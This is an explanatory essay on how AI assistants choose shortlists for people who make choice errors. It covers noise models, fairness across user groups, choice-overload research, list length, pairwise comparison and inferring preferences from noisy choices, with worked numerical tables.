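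If Alice and the app both follow the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, the misaligned app raises her success rate from 72.9% to 79.7% and lowers her average loss from 0.31 to 0.30. So for her usual utilities, the choice between the two apps is close under either model.

The models differ in how they treat equally worthless options. Under the logit rule, such options are equally easy to reject, so swapping them changes nothing. In the Mallows model, Alice confuses the motorway with whatever comes next in her ranking, even if that option is worthless to her. Which model is more realistic depends on why people make mistakes. Two wrong diagnoses may be equally useless to a doctor, but one may look much more like the right one, so leaving that one off her list would help her more.

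Song and colleagues make an error that matters for anyone applying their logit results. They say the correct ranking becomes more likely as the noise scale β increases, but their formula divides each utility by β, so it becomes less likely. For Alice's utilities, the probability of a fully correct ranking falls from 76.3% to 48.6% to 31.5% as β rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2. In their simulations, β instead stands for how much the options differ in value, which may explain the error. Their theorems are unaffected because they treat a larger β as more noise.

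### Using the same list to steer someone

An assistant that controls the contrast between options can make any of them look like the obvious choice. Suppose the app's owner earns a commission when Alice takes the ring road. She takes it 24.5% of the time when the app shows her all three routes, but 73.1% of the time when it shows her only the ring road and the town road. The app has told her nothing false, and she still makes the final choice. Unlike adding a decoy, hiding a route works even on someone whose judgment of each route stays the same.

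Alice would have trouble telling a helpful list from a manipulative one, because both show her one good route and one that she can easily dismiss. The lists differ in which route they leave out. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants choose an e-book with the help of an AI shopping assistant, which in some conditions has instructions to persuade. Participants then say whether they noticed any bias and towards which books. Their answers can reveal a push towards a book on the list, but a shopper has little chance of noticing a bias that works by leaving a book out.

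People do not necessarily want an adviser that agrees with them about everything. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from the values they preferred but recommended a decision that did not follow from those values. This preference was weaker for tasks that would give the AI more autonomy. The study looked at advice rather than shortlists, but it suggests that people may accept an unexpected recommendation if they recognise the reasons behind it. An app could, for example, tell Alice why the ring road is missing.

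### One assistant, many users

Most assistants serve people with different tastes. The navigation company in the earlier example has 100 drivers. Of these, 90 like the motorway best and ten like the ring road best. The ten rank the motorway second, and all 100 rank the town road last. Every driver has an accuracy of 1 and gets value only from their favourite. The app shows the same routes to everyone.

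| Routes shown | Motorway drivers who get their favourite | Ring-road drivers who get theirs | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Motorway and town road | 84.4% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Motorway and ring road | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The shortlist in the second row gives the highest total and suits Alice best, but it leaves out the only route the ring-road drivers want. The shortlist in the third row achieves uplift, meaning every type of user does better with the assistant than without it. An app that maximised the total would leave out the ring road whenever fewer than 13.4% of drivers preferred it.

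Song and colleagues prove that a noiseless assistant, one that always shows the same shortlist, can achieve the highest possible total. A noisy assistant varies its shortlist, so its total is an average over the shortlists it shows, and at least one of those shortlists must do at least as well as the average. But the designer has to find that shortlist. If an assistant always shows two options that only 1% of users want, adding noise improves the total, because the other 99% sometimes see other options.

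Finding the best shortlist is NP-hard, so no method is guaranteed to find it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Song and colleagues show this by translating a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected, into the shortlist problem. Each point becomes some user's favourite option, and a connection between two points means that users easily confuse those options. The best shortlist is then the largest collection of favourites that people can tell apart.

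This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. An app that shows two of 20 routes has 190 possible shortlists and can compare them all. For longer shortlists, Song and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method. It found the best shortlist for 20 options and 720 types of user in under three minutes. The method requires the designer to know how many users have each ranking.

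An assistant can end up favouring the majority even if no one designed it to. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender system that learns from its users' behaviour. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, if everyone behaves according to their real interests, majority users get their best items while minority users get something popular that isn't their favourite.

Requiring uplift usually lowers the total. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, with six options and most people's tastes similar, the largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954 on a scale where 1 is the value of a favourite. That is a modest loss for making sure that no group is worse off. Sometimes, though, no assistant can achieve uplift, because users have more favourites than the shortlist has places. If every favourite fits on the shortlist and at least one option is nobody's favourite, showing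 exactly the favourites always achieves uplift for people who value only their favourite.

### Randomness as a way to be fair

When a shortlist can't hold everyone's favourite, an assistant can give each group a chance by varying what it shows. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with three types of user, each with a different favourite, and a shortlist of two. The users are so noisy that they choose almost at random. A noiseless assistant always shows the same shortlist, which includes at most two of the three favourites, so at least one type gets nothing. A noisy assistant shows each favourite some of the time.

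The next table shows this for 100 options and three groups of equal size. The noisy assistant follows the Mallows model with an accuracy of 0.69 and ranks the three favourites first, second and third.

| Assistant | Group 1 gets its favourite | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always shows the favourites of groups 1 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33.3% |
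| Noisy | 37.5% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Rotates evenly through the three pairs of favourites | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Noise achieves uplift here, but crudely, because the noisy assistant uses 18% of its shortlist places for options that are nobody's favourite. An assistant that deliberately rotates through the three pairs treats the groups equally and achieves the same average as the noiseless assistant. The benefit comes from varying the shortlist, and ranking errors are just one way to vary it.

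Song and colleagues expect that a little noise will often be enough. If an assistant occasionally includes an unusual option, the people who want it gain a lot, and everyone else can usually ignore it. Most generative AI tools have a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are. Song and colleagues suggest raising it where users' opinions differ and lowering it where users roughly agree.

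Whether a little noise is enough depends on how well people do alone. In the 100-option example, they find their favourite only 1% of the time, so they are better off with the assistant even if it rarely shortlists that favourite. The ring-road drivers find theirs 66.5% of the time without the app. If the app normally shows the motorway and the town road, it would have to replace the town road with the ring road on more than 91% of trips before those drivers did better with it. Showing the ring road occasionally would reduce their losses, but they would still be better off without the app.

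Choosing the list at random is also fair only on average. A film fan whose favourite is left out tonight may see it tomorrow, but someone who uses an assistant once, to choose a pension, may get a list without the plan that suits her and never see another.

Researchers have found a similar trade-off in systems that classify people, for example as suitable or unsuitable for a loan. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) reports that randomising the decisions lowered a measure of how differently the system treated similar people, from 3.16 to 0.56, but also lowered a standard accuracy score, from 0.68 to 0.59. Treating similar people more alike did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

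### Sushi for 5,000 people

Song and colleagues tested the conflict between total welfare and uplift on a dataset of about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They used five of the ten kinds and imagined a restaurant that puts only three of them on its menu. Each person's favourite scored 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. (The welfare axis in their plot runs from 4.0 to 4.6, so they probably plotted scores from 5 to 1, which would not affect the comparison.)

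They compared three noiseless assistants. One maximised total welfare, another maximised the number of people who benefited, and the third followed the most common ranking in the data. They ran the comparison with diners of different accuracy.

No menu helped everybody, and in the conference version's plot, the share of people who benefited ranges from roughly 20% to 70%. Once people's accuracy passed a certain level, that share fell for all three assistants as accuracy rose further. An accurate diner gains little from a short menu that includes her favourite, because she would have found it anyway, but she loses a lot if the menu leaves it out. The assistant that maximised total welfare helped far fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy.

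The assistant that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. Song and colleagues call this the majority ranking, but only 126 of the 5,000 people held it, and all 120 possible rankings occurred in the dataset. The assistant's success may therefore depend partly on this dataset, and a designer shouldn't assume that the most common ranking is usually a good compromise.

This test uses real people's rankings with simulated mistakes. The dataset has only one ranking per person, so it can't be used to separate differences in taste from careless answers, and Song and colleagues know of no dataset that can. They assumed that everyone had reported their tastes perfectly, then added errors from the Mallows model. If some of the reported differences were really errors, people's tastes are more alike than the researchers assumed, and one menu could serve more of them.

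### An assistant that misreads the menu

Even an assistant with exactly the person's preferences can give bad advice if it misunderstands what she is choosing from. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, give the example of a user who asks an AI for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. She means economics journals, but the AI interprets "economics literature" more broadly and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

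In this model, the assistant turns the actual menu into an interpreted one, which may leave out some options and include others that aren't available. It then recommends the option it ranks highest on the interpreted menu. The user sees only the recommendation. The model's one restriction on misreading is that adding options to the actual menu can't remove any from the interpreted one.

This restriction lets an observer infer part of the assistant's ranking. Suppose the assistant recommends the ring road from a small menu and the motorway from a larger menu that includes all the same routes. The ring road must have been on the interpreted version of the small menu, so it was also on the interpreted version of the large one. The assistant recommended the motorway instead, so it ranks the motorway higher. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits their model exactly when comparisons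 of this kind never form a circle.

But good recommendations don't prove that the assistant shares the user's preferences. An app whose map lacks the town road might recommend the motorway whenever it is available and the ring road otherwise. For every menu of two or more routes, this is what Alice would want. Yet the app might rank the town road above everything else, and once the next map update added that road, the app would send her that way every time. Alice would see a warning sign only if she asked about the town road alone and the app recommended the ring road.

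The reverse can happen too. In another of Kops and Tsakas' examples, the assistant has the user's preferences but mixes up the labels. Applied to Alice's routes, it takes the motorway for the ring road, the ring road for the town road and the town road for the motorway. When she can choose between the motorway and the ring road, it mistakes them for the ring road and the town road, so it recommends the ring road. Three routes can form seven menus, and on four of them it recommends a route that isn't available.

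If the assistant only mixes up labels, and does so consistently, the user can discover both its labels and its ranking. She can ask it to choose from menus of one route, which reveals what it takes each route to be, and then from menus of two. For 20 routes, that takes 210 questions. Checking that the assistant is consistent takes more questions, since 20 routes form over a million menus. Checking only that it always recommends an available route isn't enough. An assistant that passes that test might still be ignoring different routes each time, and Kops and Tsakas show that its recommendations would then reveal nothing about its preferences.

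The model assumes that an assistant always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots often don't, and Kops and Tsakas suggest extending the model to random choice. Even so, the distinction matters when improving a bad assistant. Better maps will fix an app that shares Alice's preferences but gets the available routes wrong. If its preferences differ from hers, better maps may only make it better at finding routes she doesn't want.

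## How many options should be shown, and how much should be asked first?

Most of the shortlists so far have had two options. A longer list is more likely to include the best option, but it also gives someone who makes mistakes more ways to pick something else.

Suppose a list of one route includes Alice's best route 60% of the time, and lists of two, three, four and five include it 80%, 90%, 95% and 97% of the time. When the best route is on the list, its utility is higher than each other route's by the same amount, the gap. Alice follows the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, so she then picks the best route from a list of n routes with probability exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + n − 1). With a gap of 2 and a list of three, that probability is 78.7%. Since a list of three includes the best route 90% of the time, she picks it 70.8% of the time overall.

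| Routes shown | Best route is on the list | She takes it: gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 95% | 45.2% | 67.6% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 39.2% | 62.9% | 80.9% |

In this example, the best number of routes to show is one for a gap of 1, three for a gap of 2 and four for a gap of 3. A second route is worth adding if the gap is above 1.10, a third if it is above 1.95, a fourth if it is above 2.77 and a fifth if it is above 3.80. These gaps are measured relative to the noise scale, so an analyst can estimate them from a person's choices.

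An assistant that has no estimate of the gap could reasonably show two routes. Showing two is never the best option in the table, but it is at most 6.5 percentage points worse than the best. Showing one route can be 22.7 points worse, and showing four can be 14.8 points worse.

### Can people have too much choice?

In this example Alice always picks something, and reading a longer list takes her no time or effort. Psychologists who study choice overload ask whether more options make people less satisfied with their choice, or less likely to choose at all.

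In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upmarket grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Anyone who came to the table got a coupon for $1 off a jar. The larger display attracted more people, 60% of shoppers according to Collins in *Not the jam study again*. But only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller display. The larger display therefore sold jam to fewer than 2% of passing shoppers, which the smaller one would have matched if only 6% had stopped.

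Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but rated their chosen chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, 12% of those who had seen 30 chocolates accepted, compared with 48% of those who had seen 6.

Others have struggled to reproduce these results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe a repeat of the jam experiment with 504 people in an upmarket German supermarket, which found practically no difference. Attempts with chocolates and jelly beans also failed. The paper also combines 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, the larger set made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09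 to 0.12), compared with 0.77 in the original jam experiment.

An average near zero can come from large effects in opposite directions. In one pair of comparisons, a larger choice of pencils made almost no difference when the pencils differed in one feature (−0.12) but did harm when they differed in six (0.81). People who knew the products well or had clear preferences benefited from more options. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured the surprising result.

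In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants. They found that large assortments do more harm when the options are complex, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of assortment size.

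The two analyses are easier to reconcile if satisfaction rises with the number of options up to some point and then falls. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the conflicting results fit such a curve, with a peak that varies by setting. Suppose satisfaction peaks at 10 options for newcomers to a product and at 30 for experts. An experiment comparing 6 options with 24 could then find overload among the newcomers and the opposite among the experts.

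Alice's table shows the same pattern. Offering her four routes is worse than offering one when the gap is 1, and much better when it is 3. But the table shows how often she finds her best route, which these experiments mostly did not measure. She could make more mistakes with a long list and still be happy with her choice.

The older experiments are also a poor guide to short lists, because most compared about six options with 24 or more. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested lists of one to four options with 1.6 million consumers on an online retail platform. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* identifies the platform as Alibaba and describes the set-up. When a customer asked a seller about a product but did not buy it within five minutes,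 the platform sent a message recommending that product, either alone or followed by up to three similar ones.

Customers were most likely to buy something when a message showed two products. With three or four, purchases fell, especially for expensive items. Up to 64% of the drop came from people who didn't click on any product. In random utility models, adding options can't make a purchase less likely, so the longer lists must have discouraged people in some other way, such as through the effort of looking through them or the fear of choosing badly.

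Two is the best number here for a shop that wants to sell. It may not be best for the customer, since someone who buys nothing may have realised that she didn't need the product. These customers had already shown interest in the first item on the list, so someone who has just started looking might want more options.

People's clicks are even harder to interpret. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) reports that, across 3.4 million recommendations, showing ten related articles instead of one only doubled the number people clicked. It suggests that users may quickly feel overloaded. But a reader who wants one good article has no reason to click on ten, and the tenth recommendation is probably less relevant than the first.

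### Judging a list by its best option

The right length also depends on what is on the list. An assistant that is unsure what Alice wants could score each route by its average utility across the things she might want and show the highest-scoring ones, but this can produce a list of nearly identical routes.

Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier proposed judging the list as a whole, by its expected utility of selection. This is the utility of the option the person would pick from the list, averaged over what she might want. If she picks without error, it is

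EUS(list) = Σₜ P(t) × (highest utility on the list for type t),

where each type t is one possible set of preferences and P(t) is its probability.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Alice is in a hurry and a 40% chance that she wants a scenic drive.

| Route | Utility if in a hurry | Utility if she wants scenery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Toll road | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
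| Coast road | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The motorway and the toll road have the highest averages, but a list of those two is worth only 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. A list of the motorway and the coast road is worth 4, because it includes Alice's best route whatever she wants. The coast road is therefore a more useful addition to the motorway than the toll road is, even though it has the lowest average of the three.

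If Alice makes mistakes, the assistant has to replace the highest utility in the formula with the average utility of what she would pick. The next table does this with the logit rule.

| Routes shown | No noise | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 4 | Noise scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Motorway and toll road | 2.80 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Motorway and coast road | 4.00 | 3.93 | 2.92 | 2.27 |
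| All three | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2.74 | 2.26 |

Adding the toll road to the varied list does no harm unless there is noise, in which case Alice sometimes mistakes it for the best route. At a noise scale of 4, showing the motorway and the toll road together is worth less than showing the motorway alone.

Offering Alice both roads is better unless her choices are very noisy. If the app showed only one road, it would show the motorway, which is the right choice 60% of the time. Adding the coast road helps if she can pick the right road more than 60% of the time, which she can up to a noise scale of about 9.9. Above that, the app does better by showing only the motorway.

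*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies this measure to people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan. The program offers plans for changing the decision, such as finding a better-paid job or getting a degree first. A plan that suits the average applicant may be useless to someone with high medical bills, so the program typically shows each person two to four different plans and asks which they prefer. It learns what the person wants from these answers, allowing for noise in them.

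Two options can look different without giving the person a real choice. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, consider a planner who can measure only some of what matters to a decision-maker. Two plans are redundant if the decision-maker's unmeasured reasons for liking one are also reasons for liking the other. Two routes may be miles apart on the map, but if Alice's only unstated concern is tunnels and both have one, the second adds nothing.

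Suppose several routes look equally good to the app, but Alice's utility for each also depends on things the app can't see, which vary with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much better than average her favourite will be if she can identify it without error.

| Routes shown | Unrelated routes | Similar routes (correlation of 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
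| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.59 |

Two unrelated routes are worth more to her than ten similar ones. Each additional route also adds less than the one before. Li and Zhu prove that, under their assumptions, the total gain from a list grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of its length. They assume the person chooses without error, so the case for a long list is even weaker for someone who makes errors.

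Which routes are redundant depends on how Alice's unmeasured tastes vary across them. If those tastes change gradually from one end of the range to the other, the most useful routes to show are at the two ends. If they also vary between neighbouring routes, it is better to include some from the middle.

Li and Zhu tested the method on the problem of dividing 78 areas of Atlanta into six police zones. It produced several plans that balanced the workload well but drew the zones differently, and one resembled the plan the police department eventually adopted. The test shows that the method can handle a real planning problem, but not that it helped officials choose better, because Li and Zhu had no record of how much officials liked each plan.

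### Asking before showing

An assistant can also ask what the person wants before it makes a list. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models the trade-off between the effort of describing what one wants and the effort of looking through options. In the model, a user describes what she wants, more or less precisely, the assistant shows her n products, and she picks the one she likes best.

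In the model, each product and each user's taste is a direction in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters. The utility of a product is 1 if it points in exactly the same direction as her taste and 0 if it is at right angles to it. She wants to maximise

utility of her pick − λ_c × information in her message − λ_s × log n,

where λ_c is the cost of communicating and λ_s the cost of searching. The model measures information in the same way as rational inattention does. An answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question carries log 2 units, and doubling the list also adds log 2 to log n. The comparison is therefore between answering one more good question and looking through a list twice as long.

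If the assistant makes the best use of the message, and there are many features, the utility of her pick is approximately

√(1 − exp(−2 × (information in her message + log n) / d)).

Only the sum of the two terms matters, so she should rely entirely on the one that takes less effort. If describing what she wants takes less effort, she should describe it in detail and get a single recommendation. If searching takes less effort, she should say nothing and look through a long list.

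The answer changes if the assistant uses her message less well. Dong and colleagues think a generative AI system may by default suggest a random selection of things she might like, given what she told it. Suppose she gets a utility of 0.7 if the assistant recommends exactly the product she describes. If it instead picks at random from what people who send such messages might want, she gets only about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, because the assistant adds its own random error to hers. Showing several products makes up for some of this loss.

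With such an assistant, when communication and search costs are both moderate, the user does best to give a partial description and choose from several recommendations. When the communication cost is high enough, she should rely on search alone, in some cases even if communication still has the lower cost. When the communication cost is very low, a single recommendation is best, because even a second one adds a search cost of λ_s × log 2.

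Dong and colleagues illustrate these cases with everyday tasks. Someone who asks an AI system for a long research report does not want to read four versions, so it makes sense to write a careful request. Someone buying headphones can give a rough description and compare a few pairs. A window-shopper may not know what she wants, so she has little to communicate.

Their numerical example has 15 features and an optimal list of 15 products. But their formula for the list length is e^(αd), where d is the number of features, and with their α of 0.15, it gives 9.5 products. A list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. With 30 features and an α of 0.15, the list would have 90 products, so the recommended length depends heavily on how many features one thinks matter.

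The model also assumes that the effort of searching a list grows with the logarithm of its length. Going from 8 products to 16 therefore adds no more effort in the model than going from one to two, although reading about the extra products may take eight times as long. If effort is instead proportional to the number of products, a mix of asking questions and showing products can be best even when the assistant uses every answer perfectly.

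Suppose any of 16 routes might be the best for Alice, and each well-chosen question halves the candidates. She takes 15 seconds to answer a question and 10 seconds to read about a route. The app then shows her all the remaining routes. For the last column, we assume she answers each question wrongly one time in ten, and then chooses by the logit rule with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1.

| Questions | Routes shown | Total time | Chance she takes the best route |
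|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 160 seconds | 33% |
| 1 | 8 | 95 seconds | 46% |
| 2 | 4 | 70 seconds | 58% |
| 3 | 2 | 65 seconds | 64% |
| 4 | 1 | 70 seconds | 66% |

Asking her three questions and then showing her two routes takes the least time. A fourth question would make her slightly more likely to get the best route, but would add five seconds. If she answered 15% of questions wrongly, though, stopping after three would also be more accurate, because she could choose between the last two routes more reliably than she could answer the fourth question.

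Some preferences are also easier to describe than others. Dong and colleagues extend their model to account for this by dividing the features into those that are easier to communicate and those that are harder. The user should describe the easier ones, and the assistant should vary its recommendations on the rest. A navigation app could ask Alice whether she minds paying tolls, then show her routes with different scenery.

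### Showing two at a time

An assistant with several options to offer could show them two at a time, each time comparing the option the user picks with the next one. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that shoppers would choose better this way because they are less likely to overlook an option when they see only two. The argument is theoretical, and Das leaves the experimental test to future work.

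In Das's example, a consumer likes coffee best, then juice, then tea, and always picks the best drink she notices. When all three are offered together, she overlooks the coffee 40% of the time and so chooses it 60% of the time. In a pair, she overlooks it only 10% of the time. If she first chooses between coffee and tea, and then between that choice and juice, she ends up with coffee only if she notices it both times, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

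The improvement from 60% to 81% depends on the attention rates that Das assumed. If the person choosing overlooked the coffee only 10% of the time when she saw all three drinks, she would choose it 90% of the time, and showing pairs would make her choices worse. Das accepts that pairs have no advantage if people attend to each item equally well in both formats. If someone picks the best of three options 70% of the time, she has to be right in more than 84% of pairs for two rounds to do better.

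People may not overlook much on a short list. When Duffy and Smith's participants failed to choose the longest of up to six lines, they had nearly always looked at it. People are more likely to overlook options on a shopping page with dozens of products, advertisements and discount labels, the setting Das considers. But comparing dozens of products in pairs would take dozens of decisions, and a person could wrongly reject the best product in any comparison that included it.

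If the errors come from misjudging options rather than overlooking them, showing the options in pairs makes much less difference. Suppose the coffee, juice and tea have the same utilities as Alice's three routes (2, 1 and 0), and the consumer follows the logit rule with a noise scale of 1. If she keeps the same estimate of each drink from one pair to the next, showing pairs doesn't change her choice, because she picks the drink with the highest estimate either way. If she makes new estimates for each pair, the order of the pairs affects which drink she is likely to choose.

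| How she sees the drinks | She ends up with coffee |
|---|---|
| All three together | 66.5% |
| Coffee against tea, then the winner against juice | 64.4% |
| Coffee against juice, then the winner against tea | 64.4% |
| Juice against tea, then the winner against coffee | 77.1% |
| Pairs in random order, on average | 68.6% |

The coffee is most likely to be chosen when it comes last, because it then has to win only one comparison. Showing pairs in random order improves her chance by about two percentage points on average, but requires a second decision. An assistant with a good idea of her favourite could raise her chance further by saving it for the final pair. A seller could also favour the most profitable drink by saving it for last.

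## What can an assistant learn from choices that contain mistakes?

To draw up a shortlist for Alice, an assistant needs some idea of what she likes, and often its only evidence is her past choices. Suppose it considers two equally likely hypotheses about options A and B. Either A is better for her by one unit of utility, or B is. If she then chooses A, an assistant that assumes she never makes mistakes will be certain that A is better.

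If the assistant instead assumes that she follows the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, it expects her to pick the better option 73.1% of the time and the worse one 26.9%. Her choice of A is then 2.7 times as likely if A is better than if B is better. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the assistant raises its probability that A is better from 50% to 73.1%.

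Suppose she then chooses A again, and after that B. The choice of B cancels one of the choices of A, so the probability is 73.1% once more. The assistant that assumes no mistakes can't make sense of this record, because both of its hypotheses rule it out. For these two hypotheses and a noise scale of s,

odds that A is better = exp((choices of A − choices of B) / s).

The next table shows how sure the assistant becomes that A is better, depending on the noise scale it assumes.

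| Her choices | Noise scale 0.5 | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| A, A, B | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| A, A, A | 99.8% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| A seven times, B three times | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |

An assistant that underestimates her noise becomes too confident too early, and may drop an option from her shortlist after one or two slips.

The assistant also has to know which options Alice was choosing from. If it offers her only the ring road and the town road, her choice of the ring road doesn't show whether she prefers it to the motorway. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, a robot that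 is wrong about what someone could have chosen infers the opposite of what she wants.

### The same choices fit many preferences

If Alice takes the ring road every morning, an assistant can't tell from her trips whether she prefers it or always overestimates the traffic on the motorway. If the assistant starts out treating the first explanation as three times as likely as the second, it will still do so after 1,000 trips.

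*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which states how good each outcome is for her, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with every reward function, because for each one there is a planner that would produce that behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

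Three extreme explanations therefore fit everything Alice does. She may be perfectly rational and always do exactly what she wants. She may want the opposite of what she chooses, always picking the worst option by her own standards. Or she may care about nothing and follow a fixed routine. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to keep her away from everything she chooses.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three extremes are all about as simple as an explanation can be, since each adds only a short rule to a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. For any realistic explanation,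 there is also another of about the same length in which all her preferences are reversed and she aims for the worst outcome.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the extremes and the mirror image, given a reasonable way to measure simplicity. They also argue at length that realistic explanations are more complex than the extremes, but this is a conjecture. They conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that it can't get these assumptions from observing behaviour.

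People make such assumptions all the time. They judge that a friend has made a mistake, and other friends often agree. Nobody supposes that Alice wants to sit in traffic and fails to do so every day. So the theorem doesn't rule out inferring preferences, but it means that some of the assistant's conclusions depend on assumptions that no record of choices can test. Abaluck and Gruber's dispute with their critics over drug plans was about such assumptions. Asking Alice helps only if the assistant assumes that she is roughly right about herself, and people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

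### Counting only uncontradicted choices

One response is to make as few assumptions about error as possible. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option counts as better than another for a person only if she never picks the second when the first is available. They look for contradictions between choices she makes under different "ancillary conditions". These are features of a situation that may affect her choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf, such as the order of a list, the default or when she decides.

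Someone who behaves like the typical students in the mug experiment takes any amount above $3.12 when she chooses between a mug and money, but won't sell a mug she already owns for less than $7.12. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, $10 is better for her than the mug, and the mug is better than $2. Her choices between $5 and the mug conflict, so the rule doesn't rank them.

The rule never produces a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every finite menu has at least one unbeaten option. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs of options. But their rule can leave a lot undecided. Someone may take strawberry jam whenever the only alternatives are one other flavour or nothing, yet take nothing when she sees thirty flavours. The rule then allows either strawberry jam or nothing as a possible best choice from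 the thirty.

Random errors are a more serious problem for an assistant. If Alice mistakes the ring road for the best route one time in ten, she has only a 12% chance of making 20 trips without taking it. After she takes it even once, the motorway no longer counts as better under the rule. So the rule is better suited to contradictions between ways of presenting a choice than to random errors. An assistant could first work out what she usually chooses under each presentation, then apply the rule to those choices.

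If a person makes the same mistake however the options are presented, her choices don't contradict each other and the mistake goes unnoticed. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, which could justify ignoring an insurance choice by someone who didn't know what a deductible was. But the reason for excluding it has to come from something other than her choices. They make the same point about a person who chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because she doesn't feel what is at stake until then.

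### What decision times add

Inferring that someone prefers whatever she chooses more than half the time also depends on an assumption about her errors. Suppose the motorway is better for Alice than the ring road by 1. On 60% of mornings, an error of −2 makes it look worse by 1, and on the other 40%, an error of +3 makes it look better by 4. Her errors average out to zero, yet she takes the ring road 60% of the time.

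An assistant that fitted the logit rule to these trips would conclude that the ring road was better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* that no one can tell from choice frequencies which option is better without some assumption about how errors are distributed. They also found a way to replace that assumption with data on how long people take to decide.

People decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alice would therefore take the motorway quickly, on the mornings when it seems better by 4, and the ring road slowly, on the mornings when it seems better by 1. The slow choices are a sign that the ring road never seems much better. Alós-Ferrer and co-authors prove that a person prefers A to B if, for every time limit t,

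share of choices that are A and take at most t ≥ share of choices that are B and take at most t.

The table gives two drivers' records of 100 trips each.

| Time limit | Driver 1: motorway | Driver 1: ring road | Driver 2: motorway | Driver 2: ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 45 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both drivers take the motorway 60% of the time. If the first driver also chooses the motorway more often than the ring road within every time limit between those shown, she prefers it, however her errors are distributed. The test is inconclusive for the second driver, because her quick choices of the ring road may come from mornings on which it seems far better. It is also inconclusive for Alice, who chooses the motorway more often within a short time limit but the ring road more often overall. This is still better than the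 logit rule, which gives the wrong answer.

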